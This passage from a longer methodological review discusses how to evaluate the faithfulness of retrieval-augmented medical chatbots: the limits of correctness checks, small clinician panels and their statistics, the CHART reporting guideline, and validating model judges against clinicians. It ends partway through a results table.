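### Why correctness can't stand in for faithfulness

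Clinicians can judge whether a statement is true faster than they can compare it with 16 passages, so it is tempting to use correctness as a substitute for faithfulness. Kim and colleagues' results are a strong argument against this. They grouped the models' statements by the source cited for each one and calculated the percentage that were correct:

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
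| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1 | 93.8 |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| A source the model supplied itself | 96.4 | 85.0 |

GPT-4o's statements were almost equally likely to be correct whatever they cited. Learning that a statement is true therefore says very little about its source. Suppose that 41% of GPT-4o's statements with a retrieved citation cite a relevant passage, in line with its selection precision. Among the correct statements, the share would be:

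(0.41 × 0.971) ÷ (0.41 × 0.971 + 0.59 × 0.952) = 41.5%

If a clinician confirms that a statement is correct, the probability that it has a relevant citation rises by half a percentage point. For Llama-3.1-8B, by the same calculation, it rises from 43% to about 45%.

These figures don't measure faithfulness directly. "Irrelevant" meant a passage supported none of the must-have statements, but it could still have supported the minor statement that cited it. So we can't say that 95.2% of GPT-4o's unfaithful statements were true. But the most likely reason for such a small difference is that GPT-4o already had most of this medical knowledge from training.

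A model's knowledge from training is least reliable where a hospital most needs retrieval. The model can answer common questions about flu from its training data, but that data won't include a ward's change last month to its showering advice, from 48 hours to 72. If the hospital tests its chatbot only for correctness, and mostly on common questions, a chatbot that doesn't use the leaflets could pass.

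*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tried to count answers that were right without evidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines, with three retrieved passages for each. It got 71% right, but software found the answer in the passages for only 57.6% of the questions. At least 13% of its answers were therefore correct without evidence that the software could find.

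The paper also reports a larger figure, 33.9%, for "lucky guesses". This figure is less convincing because it counts questions where the search failed but a model judge still rated the answer as close to the passages, whether or not the answer was correct. For another 49.2% of questions, the search found the answer and the judge gave a high rating. Together the two groups make up 83.1% of questions, but only 71% of answers were correct, so some answers in these groups must have been wrong.

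Automated diagnosis can miss answers that are right only by luck. The software in *RAGExplorer* (2026), which compares general RAG systems, looks for causes of error only in answers it has labelled wrong. This saves time, but a team checking patient information should also trace a sample of the correct answers.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes for poor retrieval. For the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the annotators' verdicts about 3,200 passages to filter out passages that seemed irrelevant to the question.

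The other repair had the model write a step-by-step answer from memory, then searched with this draft instead of the original question. This could help patients in particular, because the draft is likely to contain medical terms they don't use. If someone asks about "water tablets", the draft and the relevant guideline will probably both mention diuretics.

The team tested these repairs on multiple-choice exams. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on two of them, with 32 passages per question wherever it used retrieval:

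| | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Standard retrieval | 63.6 | 62.0 |
| With filtering | 70.2 | 63.4 |
| With query rewriting | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| With both | 74.0 | 64.8 |

The paper's largest gain is 12 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, but this compares retrieval with both repairs to no retrieval. Standard retrieval accounted for 9.2 of those points, and the repairs added 2.8. The repairs helped much more on MedQA, where standard retrieval had lowered the score. For GPT-4o, retrieval with both repairs gained up to 3.4 points over no retrieval on MedMCQA and 6.6 on a very difficult specialist exam. It brought no improvement on three exams where GPT-4o already scored well.

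Both repairs carry risks for patients. The trained filter kept about 66% of the relevant passages, and one of those it discarded could contain the only warning. GPT-4o without special training kept only 32%. With query rewriting, a mistaken draft could make the system search for evidence about the wrong condition. Rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32% on MedQA, but relevance was measured by the trained filter, not by clinicians.

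The exam scores also don't show whether the repairs made answers more faithful, or whether the repairs work on patients' questions. A developer could find out by rerunning patient questions that failed before, after each change, and checking both the retrieved passages and the claims in the answers.

Reorganizing the knowledge base is another option. In *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, a study of questions about fluid therapy around surgery, experts sorted all the wrong answers by cause. Errors from irrelevant context were significantly less common when the search used a graph of linked clinical concepts instead of ordinary documents.

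### Newer models and curated collections

Kim and colleagues' figures may be too pessimistic for a hospital chatbot today. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are several generations old, and a collection of hospital leaflets would not contain off-topic material such as text about comic-book villains. The prompt also allowed the models to add outside references, which a patient-facing tool would normally forbid. Relying on one search model is probably a smaller problem, because the team tried two others with Llama-3.1-8B on the exams and none of the three was consistently best.

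*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower source, a Canadian website for people with heart failure and their caregivers. The best search model, another version of MedCPT, put the right page among its top seven results for 94% of factual questions and 92% of questions about lifestyle and self-care.

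This is far better than the 25% miss rate for patient questions in the broad collection, but the test was easier. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions from the website's pages, so the website always contained the answer. The team acknowledges that the system has trouble with lay terms and with abbreviations such as "HF" for heart failure, which real patients often use. They scored the answers by overlap with reference text and did no clinical testing.

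Finding the right page also doesn't guarantee that the model receives the right sentence. When the team kept only the 30 best-matching sentences from the retrieved pages, 72% to 73% of the sentences needed for the answer remained. On factual questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers contained 75% of the reference answer's words when the model received whole pages and 63% when it received extracts. Giving the model the whole document may be better for short leaflets.

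The cancer study by Zhang, Song and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, alongside GPT-4o. Its sources were clinical guidelines and a curated collection of 492 research papers. Retrieval failure was usually the largest cause of error and often accounted for more than half of the wrong answers. The order in which the experts checked for causes may have raised that share, but retrieval clearly still failed often despite the curation.

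Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of collection. On questions from research published after GPT-4o's training data ended, the model scored 76% without documents, 97% with the research collection, and 55% with the guidelines, which were a poor match for these questions. A hospital that connects its chatbot to the wrong documents could therefore get worse answers than with no documents. The 97% is probably a best case, because experts wrote the questions from the research collection.

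The models also refused to answer more often with retrieval, so a reviewer should trace refusals too. A refusal is appropriate if the retrieved passages lack the answer, but if they contain it, the model has failed to use them. In one multiple-choice test with the guidelines, 57.7% of Claude Opus 4's errors were appropriate refusals and 7% were refusals despite adequate evidence.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives another reason to separate these cases. Adding guideline passages slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B. The team then removed the questions where the models had stated that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. On the rest, retrieval improved Llama 3.1-8B's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. That is a concern for patient-facing tools, since many patients ask simple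 questions.

None of these studies combined a current model, real patients' questions and a hospital's own leaflets. A hospital can start by testing the search, which doesn't require generating any answers. It could run 50 recent patient questions through it and have a clinician mark which essential statements appear in the retrieved passages.

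## How much a small expert panel can establish

A review of fifty patient questions would be larger than most published ones. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, found 18 studies in which language models answered common patient questions, mostly about surgery. Most used 20 to 30 questions, two used six, and the largest used 139. The panels that judge the answers are also small, typically two to five clinical experts according to Anil and colleagues. A review of this size can show that a chatbot fails often, but it provides very little evidence about rare and dangerous failures.

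### When a panel finds no serious errors

Suppose reviewers read answers to n different questions and find no serious error. If the chatbot makes such errors at a rate p, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Answers read, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
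|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about 30 answers upwards, 3 ÷ n gives nearly the same result.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, seven nurses scored each GPT-4o version's answers to eight questions. The paper reports that their ratings did not suggest prominent safety concerns, and that larger evaluations are needed. Eight questions are too few to rule out frequent dangerous errors. As the table shows, even if none of the eight retrieval answers contained such an error, up to 31% of the system's answers to similar questions could contain one.

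A small panel may also never see a dangerous answer. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, a panel that reads eight answers has a 15% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one. The chance is 45% with 30 answers and 95% with 150. A hospital chatbot with this error rate that answers 1,000 questions a week would give about 20 dangerous answers in that time.

The upper bound assumes that the questions resemble a random sample of what patients will ask and that reviewers recognize every serious error they read. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles, so 150 answers in which they found no serious errors are compatible with an error rate of 4%. If two reviewers read every answer and each independently misses half the errors, together they miss a quarter and the bound falls to 2.6%. A panel can measure its detection rate by planting errors, such as changing 38°C to 39°C in some answers,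 and counting how many the reviewers notice.

Finding one error also reveals little about how often errors occur. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators read responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek to 30 scenarios about complications after wisdom tooth removal. Both evaluators flagged the same one of the 120 responses as containing a potentially harmful recommendation. The upper bound on the rate of such responses is 15% for the chatbot with 1 flagged response in 30, and 10% for each of the other three, which had none. These bounds are too close to rank the four chatbots by safety.

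#### Choosing a sample size

Some researchers do calculate how many questions they need, but usually for a different purpose. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of Thai drug information queries, started from an earlier finding that 26% of ChatGPT's answers to such questions were satisfactory. The researchers wanted to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points, with 90% confidence. The standard formula reproduces their minimum of 53 questions:

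n = 1.645² × 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 0.10² = 52.1, rounded up to 53

A small expert panel can distinguish a chatbot that is right a quarter of the time from one that is right half the time if its estimates have a margin of error of 10 percentage points. That margin is far too wide for measuring dangerous errors, because it would be several times larger than the error rate itself. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, a panel would need about 750 questions.

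### More raters, more chatbots and more claims

A review can contain hundreds of judgements and still cover very few questions.

The seven nurses gave 56 scores in total to the retrieval version's answers, but the upper bound still depends on the eight questions. More opinions on the same answers don't show how the chatbot would answer other questions. Each nurse had time to read eight pairs of answers, and those 56 readings would have been enough for three nurses to read each of the 17 pairs. If there were still no serious errors, this would have lowered the bound from 31% to 16%. The score for each answer would have been less precise, but the average over all answers would probably have been more precise.

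Adding chatbots also doesn't increase the number of independent questions. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity Pro. They collected 75 responses, more than the 70 their original sample-size calculation required, but that calculation treated all responses as independent. They acknowledge that the 75 responses represent only 15 independent questions.

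A question that is hard for one chatbot tends to be hard for the others, and the team's final statistical model accounted for this. The model's published estimates imply that, after accounting for differences between the chatbots, about half the remaining variation in accuracy scores came from the choice of question. A different set of 15 questions could therefore have given noticeably different averages. Comparisons between the chatbots are less affected because all five were asked the same questions. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency, likewise analysed its 220 responses as 44 groups of five. It warns that this design is weak at detecting small differences in unsafe responses, especially when such responses are rare.

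#### Claims from the same answer

Splitting answers into claims gives the largest sample sizes. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested a system from Munich in which GPT-4o answers questions using cancer guidelines and then checks its own claims. The 60 answers in their main test set contained 404 claims, typically about seven per answer.

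Claims from one answer aren't independent, because they share a question and a set of retrieved passages. If the search returns a leaflet about the wrong operation, several claims may go wrong together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than claims in different answers, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For answers with m claims each:

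effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a panel checks 60 answers of seven claims each, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 420 claims are equivalent to 420 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.2) = 191 independent claims. If the reviewers found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.6%. Treating all 420 claims as independent would wrongly lower that bound to 0.7%.

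The assumed correlation of 0.2 may be too low. In the SourceCheckup study, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and these came from just under half of its responses. If each response contained five statements, a beta-binomial model, which is standard for clustered data, would produce this pattern with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, the 420 claims would provide only as much information as 105 independent claims.

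A panel that has found some errors can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers, without having to guess the correlation. Software draws 60 answers at random from the 60 available, allowing repeats, keeps all the claims in each one, and recalculates the faithfulness rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form an interval that accounts for clustering. If there were no errors, every repetition would give a perfect score, so the panel should use the upper bound instead, with the number of questions as the cautious choice for n.

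### One reviewer or the average of seven

A review's results also depend on how much its reviewers agree. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between reviewers. An ICC of 1 means the reviewers' scores follow the same pattern, and an ICC near 0 means the scores barely depend on which answer is being scored.

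The nurses' ICC for the total score was 0.65, which the paper calls moderate. But this figure describes the average of all seven nurses' scores, and averaging cancels out much of each nurse's individual judgement. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into the figure for a single nurse, where k is the number of raters:

single-rater ICC = average ICC ÷ (k − (k − 1) × average ICC) = 0.65 ÷ (7 − 6 × 0.65) = 0.21

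The single-nurse ICC of 0.21 means that only about a fifth of the variation in one nurse's scores reflected differences between the answers. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.86 becomes 0.06 to 0.47 for a single nurse. The 0.21 is the relevant figure for a hospital that plans to have one nurse check each answer. Even this may overstate how well the nurses agreed, because the type of ICC the team used normally ignores constant differences in strictness. If one nurse had scored every answer three points lower than her colleagues did, the figure would have stayed the same.

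In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the average of five. The single-rater figure is comparable to the 0.21 for a single nurse, not to the nurses' 0.65, which is for their average rating.

This doesn't mean the nurses were careless, because the ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality and reviewers have few real differences to agree about. The nurses read answers from only two versions of GPT-4o, whereas the raters in the kidney study compared six chatbots. The studies also used different scales.

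A high ICC doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which reviewers rated ChatGPT's information as excellent or nearly so, with an ICC of 0.79, although 37% of its references were fabricated. Reviewers can agree closely on an answer's general quality without checking its sources.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

When reviewers choose between labels such as "supported" and "unsupported", researchers usually report kappa. It corrects the observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance:

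kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In the Munich study, four physicians judged whether the system's verdict on each claim was correct. All four agreed in 85% of cases and they were tied in 4%, yet kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call the low kappa an artifact, because nearly all the verdicts were correct and the agreement expected by chance was therefore very high.

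An invented example shows how far this explanation goes. Two reviewers each check the same 100 claims:

| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 85 | 7 |
| **A: unsupported** | 7 | 1 |

The two reviewers agree on 86 of the 100 claims. Each marks 92 claims as supported and 8 as unsupported, so they would agree on about 85.3% of claims by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.05.

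Some researchers prefer AC1, a measure the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for labels as unbalanced as these. It estimates chance agreement differently, as 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, which gives a score of (0.86 − 0.147) ÷ (1 − 0.147) = 0.84. Most readers would consider that very good.

The same table gives agreement of 86%, a kappa of 0.05 and an AC1 of 0.84. Between them, the reviewers flagged 15 claims as unsupported, but they had only one of these in common. If each had flagged eight claims at random, they would have shared 0.64 on average. The reviewers agree about which claims to pass, but hardly at all about which are unsupported, and the purpose of the check is to find unsupported claims. Kappa is low because of this problem, which is easy to miss if only AC1 is reported.

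Kappa can be high even when labels are unbalanced. If the two reviewers had still flagged eight claims each but agreed on six of them, kappa would have been 0.73. In the wisdom tooth study, only 1 response in 120 contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Both evaluators flagged only that one, so by the formula their kappa is 1.

However, kappa is unstable when errors are rare. In the invented example, if the reviewers still flagged eight claims each but had two in common instead of one, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.18. If reviewers put everything in the same category, kappa can't be calculated because chance agreement is 100%. This happened in the wisdom tooth study when the evaluators judged whether the chatbots had recognized the condition.

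#### The Munich figures

The published percentages allow a rough check of the Munich results, assuming that each "case" was one claim. If all four physicians agreed on 85% of claims and tied on 4%, they split three to one on the other 11%. Two physicians chosen at random would then have agreed on about 92% of claims. With that level of agreement, a kappa of 0.16 implies that the physicians marked an average of about 5% of the verdicts as wrong.

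The physicians tied on about 16 of the 404 claims, and a fifth physician decided those. Ties and lone dissenting votes account for almost all of the marks that a verdict was wrong. Even allowing for rounding, there were at most about four claims on which three or more physicians agreed that the verdict was wrong.

The artifact explanation is partly right. Chance agreement was high because errors were rare, and the physicians may have been very reliable at confirming correct verdicts. But when one of them thought a verdict was wrong, the others usually didn't all agree. Any estimate of how often the system misses errors depends on these few disputed claims, and so partly on one person's decisions.

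Readers don't need to do this reconstruction if a paper publishes the full table of verdicts, which has only four numbers when there are two reviewers. The paper should also report the share of one reviewer's flagged claims that the other also flagged. In the invented example, that share is 1 in 8.

### Agreeing on support and agreeing on truth

Reviewers might agree more when they compare an answer with a passage than when they judge whether the answer is true. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, the large study of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, provides some evidence for this. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

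| What two annotators judged | Items judged twice | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's reference came from a particular passage | 416 | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) |
| Whether a passage supports an essential statement | 1,280 | 0.76 (0.64–0.85) |
| Whether an answer contains an essential statement | 328 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) |
| Whether a statement in an answer is true | 972 | 0.51 (0.37–0.64) |

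Annotators agreed most when matching references to passages, a largely clerical task, and least when judging truth. To judge truth, they had a reference answer but could also use their own expertise or consult medical sources. The paper attributes the lower agreement to differences in clinicians' knowledge and experience. This gap in agreement is another reason to record support and truth separately.

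The comparison is imperfect, though. The annotators who judged the passages had less clinical training than those who judged the statements. The labels were also unbalanced to different degrees, which affects alpha much as it affects kappa. The support figure is for statements from a reference answer, so it may not apply exactly to a chatbot's claims.

A more important limitation is that the team merged full and partial support before calculating alpha. The resulting 0.76 measures how reliably annotators distinguished some support from none, but not how reliably they distinguished full support from partial, which is the difference between the strict and lenient faithfulness rates. A panel that plans to publish both rates should calculate agreement for both.

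The items judged twice also came from few questions. The 1,280 judgements about support correspond to 80 essential statements, each compared with 16 passages. Questions had nearly ten essential statements on average, so 80 statements amount to about eight questions. If the interval of 0.64 to 0.85 was calculated as though all 1,280 judgements were independent, it is too narrow.

These items made up about 4% of judgements about support. Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain reliable despite the moderate agreement on truth, because the same annotator assessed every model's answer to a given question. That is reasonable, since a strict annotator would lower all the models' scores together, but using the same annotator doesn't make the absolute percentages more certain.

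### Who the reviewers are and what they can see

The statistics above describe chance variation. They can't correct for a panel that differs systematically from other clinicians, or one whose members know which answer they are supposed to prefer.

#### Convenience samples

The nurses in the gynaecological cancer study were a convenience sample, recruited through professional networks because they were easy to reach. Clinicians who volunteer to rate a chatbot may be more interested in the technology than their colleagues are. Experience may also affect ratings. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study in which physicians rated information that GPT-4 had written about radiology procedures, and those with more years in practice were less comfortable with it. A panel of recently qualified volunteers might therefore give higher ratings than a panel of senior consultants.

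A convenience sample of questions is probably the bigger problem. The nurses read eight questions that the team had selected from its 17. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* used 15 search queries from Google Trends and states that its statistical results apply only to those queries. The same limit applies to any hand-picked set, though many papers don't mention it. A panel that wants an upper bound that applies to its own patients should draw questions at random from the chatbot's log, including the misspelled and confusing ones.

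#### Authors as reviewers

In the Munich study, the four physicians and the fifth who resolved their ties all co-wrote the paper. The fifth had also written the test questions and the system's prompts. The paper describes all five as blinded, which reduces the risk of favouritism. But someone who writes both the prompts and the questions may unintentionally choose questions that suit the system.

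The preventive medicine study has a similar weakness. Its investigators wrote the questions and reference answers, and two of them then scored the chatbots. Their weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, were high, at 0.88 for accuracy and 0.91 for completeness. But the two had trained together on the scoring rules and helped prepare the reference answers, so two outside clinicians might agree less. Training together is good practice, but a hospital should not expect the same agreement from staff who have only read the written rules.

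The simplest remedy is to have people outside the project judge the answers. If that isn't possible, outsiders could at least choose the questions and break any ties.

#### Visible references

These studies often lack blinding, the practice of hiding from reviewers which system wrote an answer. Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, reviewed 24 studies. Six reported full blinding and four partial blinding, while the other 14 had none or didn't mention it. Only ten published an agreement statistic, and 17 used scales the researchers had made up themselves, which makes their results hard to compare.

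Blinding can also fail. The nurses had to score the references, which could reveal the retrieval version, and so could its length, which averaged about 371 words against 309 for the other version. A nurse who recognized the better-sourced answer might also have scored it higher for accuracy, but the small differences outside the sources domain suggest that this had little effect.

Reviewers need to see the retrieved passages to judge faithfulness, but they can be blinded to which model, prompt or version of the system produced each answer. To keep them blinded, citations should have the same format throughout, and answers from different versions should appear in random order. At the end, reviewers can guess which version produced each answer. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding failed and the paper should report that.

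### What small reviews are good for

One clear failure is informative at any sample size. If a chatbot tells a patient with a fever to wait two days when the leaflet says to call the ward at once, the developer has an error to fix. To find such failures, reviewers should choose the questions most likely to cause them, such as those about doses, pregnancy or warning signs. They should keep these questions separate from any random sample, because the error rate on difficult questions doesn't apply to ordinary use.

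Small reviews can also detect large problems and large differences. If 12 of 30 answers omit an urgent warning, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 25% to 58%. Even a rate of 25% is a good reason to delay a launch. The cancer team detected the gain in the score for sources with only eight questions, although the 95% interval was wide, from 0.92 to 3.44 points.

A pilot is also the easiest way to plan a larger review. Having two clinicians independently check ten answers exposes unclear rules and gives rough estimates of how long each answer takes to check and how strongly errors cluster within answers.

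The larger review needn't happen all at once. If clinicians check 25 randomly chosen answers each week once the chatbot is in use, they will have read 300 after 12 weeks. If none contains a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. One reviewer could read every answer, and a second could read a random subset plus any answers the first flagged. The count should start again whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the search, because answers from the old system are only weak evidence about the new one. A new leaflet affects fewer questions, but the panel should still check new answers to those questions.

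### What the CHART guideline asks for

Readers can judge these issues only if papers describe what the panel did. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* examined 137 studies, most of them from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Only 97 reported the number of evaluators, and 54 reported when the researchers questioned the chatbot.

That review led to the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. A total of 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, took part in two rounds of voting on what it should contain. A panel of 48 then agreed on a checklist of 12 items with 39 subitems. Several of them concern the size and independence of a panel. CHART asks researchers to state:

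- how many people evaluated the answers, and their backgrounds
- whether patients or the public took part in the evaluation
- whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing
- how the researchers determined the sample size
- the reference standard for a successful answer
- the results of any assessment for harmful, biased or misleading responses
- any conflicts of interest

It also asks for the model's version, the dates of the queries, the prompts and every response. These let another team repeat the review or apply stricter rules to the same answers.

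CHART is a reporting guideline, and Huo and colleagues point out that it is not a tool for judging quality. A study can satisfy the item on sample size by stating that no sample size was calculated. The phimosis study followed CHART as far as its records allowed, and reported that it had 15 purposely selected queries, no power calculation and no protocol written in advance. Reporting these details makes the study easier to interpret, but its results are still based on only 15 queries.

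The CHART checklist covers chatbots in general, so it leaves out some details that a faithfulness review needs. It counts a model with retrieval as a "tuned model" and includes items on its data and settings, but no item specifically requires the passages retrieved for each question, and none mentions agreement between reviewers. A panel that follows CHART should also publish the retrieved passages, the number of separate questions behind its claims, and the table of verdicts showing how often its reviewers flagged the same claims.

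## Using a language model as judge

A clinician panel may be able to check a few hundred answers, but a busy chatbot can write that many in a day. Developers therefore often use a second model, called a model judge, to compare answers with their sources. Its main advantage is speed. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, describes a test on summaries of patient records in which the judge took 22 seconds per summary and physicians took about 10 minutes. But the judge makes mistakes too, so its scores are hard to interpret until someone has measured how many unsupported claims it misses and how many supported claims it flags.

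### Calculating the score

The usual automated score comes from *Ragas* (2023), a tool for evaluating RAG systems. One prompt has a model turn each sentence of the answer into one or more claims. A second prompt gives the model these claims with the retrieved passages and asks which ones the passages support. Then:

faithfulness = claims the judge finds supported ÷ all claims

This is the same calculation the clinicians used, but with a yes-or-no verdict. The more often the judge counts partial support as a yes, the closer the score is to the lenient rate rather than the strict one. For the wound-care answer, the strict rate was 50% and the lenient rate was 75%.

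Other tools use the name "faithfulness" for a different measure. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which lowers the score only for claims that contradict the passages. The wound-care answer would get 100%, because the leaflet doesn't mention towels or baths. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a version that received no passages scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict. The paper calls this an artefact and recommends reading faithfulness alongside a relevance score. That would not help much with patient information, because an invented instruction can still be relevant. A tool that counts unsupported claims as failures is a better choice.

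### Testing a judge against clinicians

Two rates describe how well a judge finds unsupported claims:

sensitivity = unsupported claims the judge flags ÷ all unsupported claims

specificity = supported claims the judge passes ÷ all supported claims

Some papers treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. In those papers, specificity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags.

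To measure these rates, clinicians label a sample of claims using the same passages and written rules as the judge, but without seeing its verdicts. If they read only the claims that the judge flagged, they can measure how many flags are right but not how many unsupported claims it missed. A random sample avoids this problem but may contain too few unsupported claims. If 3% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 will include about three.

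*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a good way to choose answers for testing a judge of unsafe clinical answers. Without using the judge's labels, the team picked 72 answers written under conditions likely to produce unsafe ones, such as missing patient information or a prompt that forced the model to commit to an answer. The judge flagged seven of the eight answers that clinicians considered unsafe, but with only eight cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. It also raised many false alarms. In another set of 120 answers, it flagged 44% as unsafe, while clinicians flagged 6.7%.

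A panel testing faithfulness could similarly include questions for which the search works badly. It could also include good answers with planted errors, although a judge may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

### The two Mayo Clinic judges

Some researchers report how well the judge's scores correlate with clinicians' scores instead of reporting its error rates. Prabha and colleagues did so in their study of postoperative advice (July 2026), which compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was the model alone, one was fine-tuned (trained further) on 450 expert-written questions and answers, one used retrieval, and one used both. Each answered 150 questions, of which 100 were routine, 20 described emergencies and 30 were unrelated to postoperative care.

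Gemini 2.5 Pro and one blinded clinician each scored every answer for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives their average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives Spearman's correlation between their scores, which is 1 if both ranked the answers the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Version | Judge | Clinician | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.7 (1.70) | 3.8 (1.64) | 0.90 |
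| Fine-tuned | 4.4 (1.08) | 4.4 (1.10) | 0.88 |
| With retrieval | 4.5 (0.95) | 4.6 (0.94) | 0.82 |
| Both | 4.6 (0.84) | 4.7 (0.69) | 0.73 |

The correlation fell as the systems improved. The paper suggests that automated evaluation may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. A simpler explanation is that the better systems' scores are bunched near 5, so small disagreements are enough to change their order. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, the scatter they leave unexplained is the standard deviation × √(1 − correlation²), which is 0.74 points for the model alone and 0.57 for the version with both. In absolute terms, the judge was probably closer to the clinician on the best system than on the worst.

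The 30 unrelated questions may also have inflated the 0.90. Used alone, the model had no instruction to refuse such questions and answered all of them. If the reference answer was a refusal, the judge and the clinician could easily agree on low scores for those answers.

These correlations don't show how many unfaithful answers the judge would catch. They also can't validate a judge that reads retrieved passages, because the judge tested here compared the answers with experts' reference answers.

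Using reference answers also carries risks. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which medical experts and a model judge disagreed. The model judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. A judge could therefore pass an answer that repeats the reference's phrases but applies them to the wrong condition. Prabha and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on a single clinician and that a Gemini judge may favour answers from another Gemini model.

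#### A test on real patients' questions

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger test by several of the same Mayo Clinic researchers. It used 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two physicians independently classified each exchange before the judge evaluated it, and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician when necessary. The team had refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated exchanges and left it unchanged for the real ones.

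The judge flagged 322 of the 357 answers that physicians considered incorrect (90%) and 50 of the 928 correct ones (5%). It received the passages that the chatbot had retrieved, but also had its own knowledge base and could fall back on general medical knowledge. "Incorrect" included incomplete answers, failed searches and unnecessary advice to call emergency services. The result is good evidence that a judge can help monitor a chatbot, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

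Of the judge's 372 flags, 322 were correct, partly because errors were common. Physicians rated 28% of the exchanges as incorrect. If only 3% had been incorrect, the same judge would have caught about 27 errors per 1,000 answers and raised about 52 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags would have been correct.

### The Munich fact-checking system

The Munich system, which Vladika and colleagues tested on cancer and neurology questions, uses a judge to correct answers as well as score them. GPT-4o carries out every step:

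1. It answers the question from seven retrieved passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. It can also use the question as a source, so that it doesn't reject details about the patient.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

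Because of the new search in step 3, the system doesn't strictly measure faithfulness. A claim that the original passages don't support will pass if the new search finds support for it elsewhere in the guidelines. This is reasonable for correcting answers, but it could hide that the model answered from memory.

Physicians, or in two sets a medically trained scientist under a physician's supervision, then assessed the system's verdicts. All figures except the counts are percentages:

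| Question set | Questions | Claims | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hallucinations detected |
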